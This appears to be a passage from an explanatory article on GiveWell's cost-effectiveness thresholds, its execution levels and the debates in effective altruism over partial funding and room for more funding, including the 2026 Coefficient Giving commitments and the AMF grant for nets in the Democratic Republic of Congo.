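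The surplus soon disappeared. GiveWell (2022) reported in July that it expected to find $750 million of opportunities worth at least 6 times cash that year but to receive only $500–600 million. Financial markets had fallen, and Open Philanthropy had cut its planned contribution from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell had also miscalculated its cash flows and rolled over much less money than it had announced. It now expected to raise the threshold to 10 times cash, so that it would not spend on weaker grants early in the year and then lack money for better ones.

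Miranda Kaplan of GiveWell agreed with a reader that the level had been somewhat arbitrary. GiveWell had tried to set it so that grants would roughly match income, but income was hard to predict. Kaplan thought this was a reason to set a firmer threshold and use savings to even out changes in income. GiveWell later decided to begin each year with enough money for that year's grants from its more flexible funds. Previously, it had aimed to end each year with nothing left.

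| Date | Threshold (benchmark = 1) | Money and opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 8, with some grants at 5–8 | $560 million forecast, $450 million of uses |
| Early 2022 | about 6 | More money expected than uses |
| July 2022 | probably 10 | $500–600 million forecast, $750 million of uses at 6 or more |
| November 2025 | 8 | $616 million raised and $427 million directed in the year to January 2026 |
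| By July 2026 | 6 | About $1 billion of grants expected in 2026 |

In the later figures, the benchmark no longer equals GiveWell's estimate of what cash transfers achieve. GiveWell (2026) bases the benchmark on the increase in recipients' consumption. In 2024, GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's main program was 3 to 4 times as cost-effective as it had previously thought (GiveDirectly, 2024). A grant worth 6 times the benchmark is therefore about 1.5 to 2 times as cost-effective as giving cash through that program.

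The execution levels took into account how likely a charity was to need the money, and the threshold does not. Suppose a charity asks for $20 million for a program worth 10 times the benchmark, and there is a 30% chance that it will need the last $5 million this year. With a threshold of 8 times the benchmark, the whole program qualifies. The execution levels would have put the last $5 million in Level 2, and GiveWell might have ranked it below a program worth 4 times the benchmark that was certain to need the money. GiveWell can still consider whether a charity will need the money when it investigates a grant.

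The threshold can be applied to any organisation's program, and it helps GiveWell decide when to save money instead of spending it. The execution levels ranked the gaps of a few charities and had no such cut-off.

### The expansion of 2026

In December 2025 GiveWell (2025) announced that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. GiveWell then lowered its threshold from 8 to 6. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that this could add about $90 million in grants that year.

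In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to $1 billion. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the increase partly by comparing thresholds. Coefficient Giving was halving the threshold for its own global health grants, to a level it put at about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale. GiveWell's threshold was 6, so moving a dollar from Coefficient Giving's weakest grants to GiveWell's weakest would do more good. The 2018 yardstick applied the same principle to gaps within one budget.

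Coefficient Giving also expected Good Ventures and others to give much more to global health in later years. It wanted to fund good programs before they had many donors, and to give charities time to hire staff and enter new regions so that they could absorb larger sums later. GiveWell had made the same case for capacity-relevant funding in 2015. This time, building capacity was a reason to enlarge the whole budget, and nobody separated out the money that would do it. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that this was also a gamble, because the expected money depended on very volatile assets and might never arrive.

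The largest single grant, $276 million, followed in August. Coefficient Giving (2026) contributed $212 million and GiveWell $64 million so that AMF could distribute nets throughout the Democratic Republic of Congo from 2027 to 2029. Ten of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have begun the period without funding. In 2013 GiveWell had suspected that AMF might do better with enough money for an entire country than with a moderate increase. The new grant was large enough to test that idea. GiveWell also expected the campaigns to be easier to organise because the grant came at the start of the planning cycle.

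According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, the grant will pay for 92 million nets, but GiveWell thinks people would have received 46 million of them anyway. The cost is therefore $3 per net and $6 per additional net. GiveWell estimates that the grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. The execution levels did not account for the chance that another funder would pay for the same nets, and here that chance matters at least as much as the chance that AMF would need the money.

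### Whether the conditions of 2015 have returned

Coefficient Giving had called its $1 billion a "one-off surge". Four months later, on 30 November, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028.

These sums are large even compared with GiveWell's recent forecasts. Earlier that autumn, GiveWell expected to grant over $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025. It expected to grant more than $1 billion outside malaria in 2027. For malaria, it was aiming for at least $2.5 billion between 2027 and 2032. Coefficient Giving has now promised 80% of that minimum for the first two of those six years.

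There are some signs that money is arriving faster than GiveWell can place it. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell (2026) raised $189 million more than it directed, though its new reserves policy would produce a surplus anyway. As of 30 November, Reid counted about $373 million in grants that Coefficient Giving had funded on GiveWell's advice in 2026, well short of $1 billion. Grants often come late in the year, so the final total may be much higher.

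Reid still expects GiveWell to find far more good opportunities than it can fund. GiveWell has more than doubled its research staff in two years, and it has begun to use large international organisations that already work with governments. It is providing an initial $55 million through a partnership with the Global Fund (2026), and up to $214 million for the malaria vaccine program of Gavi (2026), the international vaccine alliance. In *Closing the malaria gap* (2026), the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) estimates that it could use $4–5 billion in new funding over six years. That is about $670–830 million a year, roughly twice the $347 million it raised in its 2026 financial year, including GiveWell's grant.

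Some of the conditions of 2015 have therefore returned. GiveWell again has a funder willing to give more than GiveWell can quickly allocate, and again wants to help charities grow. But it now has many more programs and organisations to choose from. It can also hold money itself until it finds a use for it, whereas in 2015 a charity that received too much would probably have kept the excess. Coefficient Giving will pay the new malaria money to GiveWell, which will make the grants and can redirect the money if one program falls behind.

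This flexibility ends once GiveWell commits the money to a charity for several years. The Congolese grant includes a second round of nets in five areas with especially severe malaria, but only if the national malaria program agrees. GiveWell had this kind of non-financial bottleneck in mind when it created the execution levels.

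## How effective altruists used and disputed the idea

### Readers' first responses

Most of the direct evidence of how people received the new categories comes from the comments under GiveWell's announcements. In November 2015 Peter Hurford, a reader of GiveWell's blog, liked seeing the ranked gaps as "a queue of opportunities". He asked whether another $10 million would go to the standout charities if donors had already closed every gap in the table. GiveWell thought it would most likely hold the money until the top charities could use more.

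In a December 2016 comment to GiveWell, Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, praised the three levels as "a form of diminishing marginal value of donations". He preferred them to sharply drawn gaps but thought GiveWell could go further. He argued that a large gift, even one that exceeded what a charity needed for the next financial year, would be a strong signal or a guarantee that the charity could afford to expand, which might let it spend faster in later years.

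This objection matters for the levels because a gift could itself raise N, the extra money that a charity can use. AMF's history partly supports Ord. AMF needed money in hand to pursue its large deals in 2015, but in 2013 having money had not been enough for it to reach agreements. GiveWell's definition of a bottleneck covered plans a charity already had for future years, but not plans it would make only after a large gift.

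GiveWell's published reply to Ord addressed only his other question, why GiveDirectly was still a top charity when its estimated cost-effectiveness was 10–25% of the others'. GiveWell said the estimates were uncertain enough that donors with plausible values could prefer GiveDirectly. Ord had also written that he had come to see how valuable it was to help GiveDirectly get started, which is the argument for capacity-relevant funding.

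Vipul Naik (2016), in *GiveWell money moved in 2015*, used the levels to measure donors' response. Donors other than Good Ventures gave AMF $15.5 million on GiveWell's recommendation in 2015, or 56% of the Level 1 gap that Good Ventures had left. Their donations equaled 54% of the Level 1 gap for SCI and 78% for GiveDirectly. Naik warned that these percentages were rough, because the donations covered the whole year and GiveWell had already subtracted those made before it measured the gaps. His figure for Deworm the World, 34% of its Level 2 gap, means little, since Good Ventures was already filling that gap.

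The ranking seems to have had limited influence on the largest donors. GiveDirectly came last in GiveWell's advice to individuals but received $19.4 million, more than AMF. Naik suspected that much of this came from the eight people who each gave $1 million or more. Some of them may have given before GiveWell published the ranking in November. GiveWell's two co-founders, by contrast, gave their entire donations to AMF.

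### The dispute over partial funding

Donors could also see from the ranking what Good Ventures had left unfunded. GiveWell had considered three ways for a large foundation to coordinate with smaller donors. The foundation could fill whatever gap they left (which GiveWell called "funging", from "fungible"), match their gifts, or pay what seemed a fair share regardless of what the others did ("splitting"). GiveWell chose splitting because it feared that a reputation for filling every gap would give other donors a reason to avoid the causes Good Ventures supported.

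Another reader, Jamie Cassidy, objected in December 2015 that Good Ventures could comfortably give away $250 million a year, 5% of at least $5 billion. Filling every gap ranked above GiveDirectly's Level 2 would have cost only about $178 million. Cassidy wanted the foundation to reconsider in February, with a view to filling them all, and doubted that this would drive many donors away. Cassidy thought that few donors considered coordination and that those who did would presumably be glad to see the charities funded. Partial funding might even put donors off, in Cassidy's view, because they could ask why they should pay for something a rich foundation had declined to fund in full.

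Cassidy also proposed a different formula. GiveWell had arrived at $44.4 million by taking the larger of X, the $24.9 million of incentive and capacity-relevant gaps, and half of Y, the $88.8 million of all the strong gaps. Cassidy's version was

X + (Y − X)/2 = $56.85 million.

Under this formula, Good Ventures would fund the most important gaps and then half of the rest. GiveWell expected other donors to give $15 million. After those donations, GiveWell's own formula would leave about $29 million of the strong gaps unfilled, and Cassidy's would leave about $17 million.

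Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld, defended the original formula. The most important gaps were part of the pool he wanted individuals to fill half of in the long run, so he saw no reason to set them aside first. He agreed that most donors would prefer funging, but thought this was only because it would let them stop giving without any loss to the charities. If they kept giving, each dollar would in effect go to Good Ventures' whole portfolio, which included grants that many of them found controversial. He denied that leaving the gaps open was a waste, because Good Ventures would keep the money and spend it later. His guess that current opportunities were better than future ones was tentative, so he expected to lose little by waiting.

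Cassidy accepted that GiveWell's conclusion followed if donors lost so little by waiting, but doubted that premise, because if effective altruism grew, more donors would compete for the best opportunities and have to accept weaker ones. Martin Randall preferred Cassidy's formula but wanted some good funding gaps to stay open all year so that other people would have a reason to start giving. He called this "room for more altruism".

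A year later Good Ventures had a different reason for holding back. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, wrote that coordination with other donors had not affected the size of that year's contribution. He was now comparing the top charities with the "last dollar", meaning the money that Good Ventures would spend at the end, after it had saved it for years. He imagined four ways in which that dollar might turn out to be five times as valuable as a gift to the top charities today. For example, the foundation might come to value the far future or animals more highly, or find large opportunities to reduce the risks of advanced AI. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be

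1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

If the last dollar has a 34% chance of being worth five times as much as a gift today, it is worth about 1.7 times as much on average, even if saved money is worthless in every other case. But Karnofsky made up the 10% probabilities behind the 34% for illustration. If each were 5%, the last dollar would be worth only 0.93 times as much as a gift today under the same pessimistic assumption.

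Taken alone, this argument supported giving the top charities as little as possible. Karnofsky recommended $50 million anyway, close to the previous year's level. He did not trust his estimate enough to make a sudden cut that would disrupt the charities' plans, and he was uncomfortable with putting everything into unconventional causes. He also thought he had spent too much of 2016 on coordination and too little on the last dollar. GiveWell took no position on the last dollar, since its job was to recommend charities, not to plan Good Ventures' long-term budget.

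In its March annual review, GiveWell (2017) estimated that in 2016 it had left "over $100 million worth of very strong opportunities" unfilled, meaning Level 1 and Level 2 gaps at its top charities other than GiveDirectly. For most of its history, GiveWell had believed it had more money than good places to give it. Now it planned to work harder at finding donors, a job that only one employee did full-time. The levels informed this decision about GiveWell's own work by separating the gaps that charities would probably or quite possibly need filled from the speculative ones.

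In early 2017, the writer Ben Hoffman argued in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* that GiveWell's reasons for partial funding did not make sense. He found it strange that GiveWell's favourite charities were not fully funded when Good Ventures planned to give away around ten billion dollars on GiveWell's advice. He thought that if fairness depends on means, Good Ventures' fair share was more than 80%, not half. An 80% share of the $88.8 million of 2015 is $71 million, which leaves $17.8 million, close to what GiveWell expected from everyone else. Good Ventures could therefore have kept splitting the funding and still seen nearly all the strong gaps filled. This is a good objection to the 2015 decision, but it has less force against the 2016 one, which did not rest on a fair share.

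Hoffman also rejected an ethical argument for leaving gaps open. GiveWell had worried that a promise to fill any remaining gap would deceive donors, who would think their gifts were saving lives at the published cost when they were only saving Good Ventures money. Hoffman replied that, by GiveWell's own account, anyone who took those figures literally was already misled. That may be so, but unless GiveWell explained the promise clearly, even donors who knew how uncertain the figures were could be wrong about whether their gifts changed anything.

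Another reason for splitting was that a charity might do worse if it depended on a single donor. Hoffman answered in *GiveWell*, a series of essays on the same dispute, that charities' funding varies too much for a blanket 50–50 rule to make sense. SCI, for example, got most of its unrestricted money through GiveWell, while Sightsavers was a large organisation with many other programs.

Later, in *A drowning child is hard to find*, Hoffman went further and doubted that health in poor countries had a large funding gap at all, arguing that there were too few excess deaths to account for one. Even if he was right, a few charities could still have been $100 million short for the coming year, and the execution levels measured only that kind of shortfall.

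### Impact as a curve

In May 2017 two researchers writing for the Centre for Effective Altruism proposed an alternative to funding gaps. *Defining returns functions and funding gaps* (Max Dalton, 2017) distinguished these gaps from "returns functions", which give a charity's impact for every possible amount of funding. *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (Dalton and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) compared the two. According to the reference site Effective Altruism Concepts, Dalton and Cotton-Barratt concluded that returns generally diminish smoothly, so a curve is usually clearer than a gap with a definite end.

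The execution levels lie somewhere between the two. Suppose each dollar used by the hypothetical charity from earlier (Charity A), whose levels end at $10 million, $16 million and $20 million, does 10 times as much good as a cash transfer. Charity B has the same levels but works in the best places first, so the value of its work falls steadily from 10 for the first dollar to 5 for the 20 millionth. If a dollar not needed this year counts for nothing, the next dollar is worth the following:

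| Extra money so far | Chance the next dollar is needed | Value at A (cash = 1) | Value at B (cash = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| $16 million | 20% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| $20 million | 5% | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The levels supply the second column, which is three points on a curve. These points show that the chance of need falls and roughly how fast, but not how A and B differ. Suppose a donor could also give to a third charity that is certain to need the money and does 3 times as much good as cash. If the chance of need falls in a straight line between $10 million and $16 million, the donor should switch from A to the third charity at $14 million, and from B at about $11.6 million. A ranking that treats Level 2 as one block has to put all $6 million of it either above or below the third charity, so some of the money ends up in the wrong place for both A and B. In 2016, GiveWell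 reduced this error by splitting some levels and ranking the parts separately.

A smooth curve can also mislead if the value of money changes abruptly. A commenter on Dalton's *Returns Functions and Funding Gaps* (2017), the Forum post that introduced the two papers, suggested that GiveWell might know enough about a charity's budget to see where this happens, and gave the division between capacity-relevant and execution funding as an example. Dalton thought such changes unlikely at GiveWell's charities and was not sure whether GiveWell believed in them.

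Much charitable work comes in large pieces, such as a minimum order of nets. The same thread contains a good explanation of why the curve may still look smooth to a donor. Someone who gives $1,000 rarely knows how close the charity is to its next order, so each gift has some chance of completing it. This reasoning applies less well to a foundation that can pay for the whole order, or even for a whole country's nets, and therefore needs to know where the curve jumps.

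Dalton and Cotton-Barratt also gave an argument that weakens the case for the levels. If a charity does not need a gift this year, it can raise less next year, and its other donors can then support something else. As long as those donors choose well, little value is lost. In the earlier formula, v × [p + (1 − p) × r], r, the share of its value that late money keeps, is then close to 1. If r is 0.9, a typical Level 1 dollar keeps about 98% of its full value and a typical Level 3 dollar 91%, so the distinction hardly matters. But the freed money does not always go to a good use, as GiveWell had feared with Evidence Action.

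Open Philanthropy did adopt a curve. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the EA Forum, it modelled the value of GiveWell's marginal dollar in 2021 as proportional to

M^(−0.375),

where M is the amount GiveWell spends. Each doubling of M then lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%. Growth from $418 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2026 would lower it by 28%, and would take a threshold of 8 down to about 5.8. GiveWell's threshold in fact fell to 6. This may be partly coincidence, since GiveWell had lowered it before Coefficient Giving promised the $1 billion and had also hired many more researchers.

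### How far the levels spread

There is little evidence that other people used the execution levels in their own estimates. Dalton's post linked to a GiveWell page that used the categories, but the abstracts of the two papers mention neither the categories nor the levels. Effective Altruism Concepts credits GiveWell with the idea of room for more funding (RFMF) but leaves out the levels. The EA Forum's entry on RFMF lists a 2016 GiveWell page as further reading. Jonas, the reader who had asked about the time period, was the most enthusiastic, calling the 2016 announcement "the most elaborate operationalization of RFMF on the internet".

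Animal Charity Evaluators (2018), which evaluates animal charities roughly as GiveWell evaluates global health charities, used a method that looks similar. It gave each charity's room for more funding as a range, generally one that it thought had a 90% chance of containing the true figure. For Animal Equality, the range was $2–5 million for the following year. The evaluator thought the true figure was equally likely to fall above or below the range, which implies a 5% chance that the charity could use more than $5 million, the same probability that defined GiveWell's Level 3. But Animal Charity Evaluators explained its ranges without mentioning the levels, and 90% intervals are common in statistics, so it probably did not get the idea from GiveWell. It used the ranges to check in mid-2018 whether any of its top charities had nearly run out of room for more funding, rather than to rank one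 charity's second million dollars against another's first.

Other writers also found a single figure inadequate but divided the funding gap differently. *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps*, which draws on work with new charities, separates gaps by cause, organisation size and number of independent funders. It points out that GiveWell usually looks for organisations that can absorb perhaps $10 million a year, so a small charity can lack funding even in a field that seems to have plenty of money. Melanie Basnak, a grantmaker who funds organisations that raise money for effective charities, considers which employees a grant would pay for. An organisation growing from two staff to four might hire its first adviser for very rich donors, and that hire could do more good than the earlier spending. This reasoning is very close to capacity-relevant funding, but Basnak could easily have reached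 it without GiveWell.

### The arguments of 2026

The $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo revived the question of when a charity has enough money. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors and manages a global health fund, argued that it makes no sense to call AMF "full", because almost any charity could use more money somehow. He preferred to say that the Congolese program was now funded at a "price" of about 16 times GiveWell's benchmark. AMF's next project might be at 12 times the benchmark, still double GiveWell's threshold of 6.

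Lewars's "price" corresponds roughly to the height of the returns curve, although the word is confusing because a higher price means a better deal for the donor. The figure of 16 is an estimate for the whole grant, but a donor deciding whether to give more needs the value of the next dollar, which may be lower. The price also doesn't measure how soon a charity will need the money. Lewars treated that separately, distinguishing money that is uncommitted, committed for later, or already at work. He thought the grant should matter mainly to donors who dislike having their money sit unspent.

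Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment had already started an argument about how much GiveWell could absorb. The head of Fortify Health, a charity that has received GiveWell money, welcomed the commitment but feared that the money would go to large organisations that can spend quickly, which would then outbid smaller ones for staff. He proposed reserving part of it for small and medium-sized charities and helping them build the capacity to use it. Lewars added that the commitment covered most or all of what GiveWell expected to grant in 2026, so other donors could support smaller organisations that year and return later if GiveWell needed them. Good Ventures had feared this reaction in 2015, when it left gaps open so that other donors would keep giving, but Lewars saw it as an opportunity.

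A GiveWell employee, speaking personally, replied that this treated GiveWell's grantmaking as fixed. Before the commitment, many people had assumed that GiveWell could grant only $500–600 million in 2026, but its expectations roughly doubled when the money became available. The employee thought there must be a limit, but saw no reason to think it was $1 billion.

Lewars answered that his argument needed only that some limit exist, and a reasonable belief that the money already promised would reach it. Expectations had doubled, but GiveWell had granted about $400 million in most recent years. By his count, it had taken in more than it granted in 2021, 2022 and 2023, and almost certainly in 2025. He said he would bet on the same happening in 2026.

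Events since 2021 partly support each side. That year GiveWell planned to hold back $110 million, and Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* reported a backlash. The surplus was gone within a year, as Hassenfeld told donors at an event in December 2022. But it disappeared partly because donors had less to give, which isn't evidence that GiveWell can place much more money. By 30 November 2026, well under half of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion had gone into grants, which supports Lewars's view so far.
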